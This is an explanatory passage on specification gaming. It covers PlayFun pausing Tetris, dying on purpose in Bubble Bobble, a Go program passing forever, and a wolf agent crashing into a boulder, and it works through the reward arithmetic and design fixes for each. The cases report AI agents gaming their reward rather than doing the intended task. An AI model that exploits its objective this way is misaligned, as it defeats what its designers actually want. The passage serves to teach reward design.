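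PlayFun was a search program, not a reinforcement learning agent, but a reward could also teach an agent to pause the game to avoid losing. If losing subtracts L points and nothing else happens after a pause, pausing is worth 0 and playing on is worth −L. Pausing is better for any L above zero, so a harsher penalty for losing would only strengthen the incentive to pause. The lost robot that never called for help had the same problem.

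A penalty of c on every paused step would make pausing worse than losing at once if c/(1 − γ) > L. But if the designer also applied the penalty to ordinary steps, the agent would have a reason to lose quickly, since every game of *Tetris* eventually ends in a loss. Removing the pause button is safer than adding a penalty.

Murphy's paper documents a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes two related cases. In one, Murphy's program PlayFun died on purpose in *Bubble Bobble* to reach the place where the player reappears. In the other, a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. The list cites slides from a talk for the Go case.

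### The wolf and the boulder

In a game reportedly built by students, a wolf had to catch sheep and lost points as time passed. It learned to run into a boulder instead, which ended the round and the penalty. Of the reported failures, this one fits a step penalty best but is the least well documented. It circulates online as an anecdote that is hard to trace to a first-hand account, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

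The arithmetic, at least, supports hitting the boulder when the wolf is unlikely to catch a sheep. Suppose catching a sheep earns 10 points, hitting the boulder loses 1, each second loses 0.1, and a round lasts at most 20 seconds. A wolf that hits the boulder immediately scores −1. A wolf that hunts for the full 20 seconds and catches a sheep with probability p scores 10p − 2 on average, which is worse than −1 when p is below 0.1.

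A good hunter that needs 10 seconds to make a catch gets 9 points, so with these numbers hunting is the best policy, and hitting the boulder is better only for an agent that can't yet hunt well. An agent that learns to hit the boulder at that stage never gets better at hunting, much like a walking robot that learns to stand still for its per-step bonus. Raising the boulder's penalty above 2 points would make hitting it worse than hunting for the whole round and catching nothing. Letting the round continue after a collision would also fix the problem.
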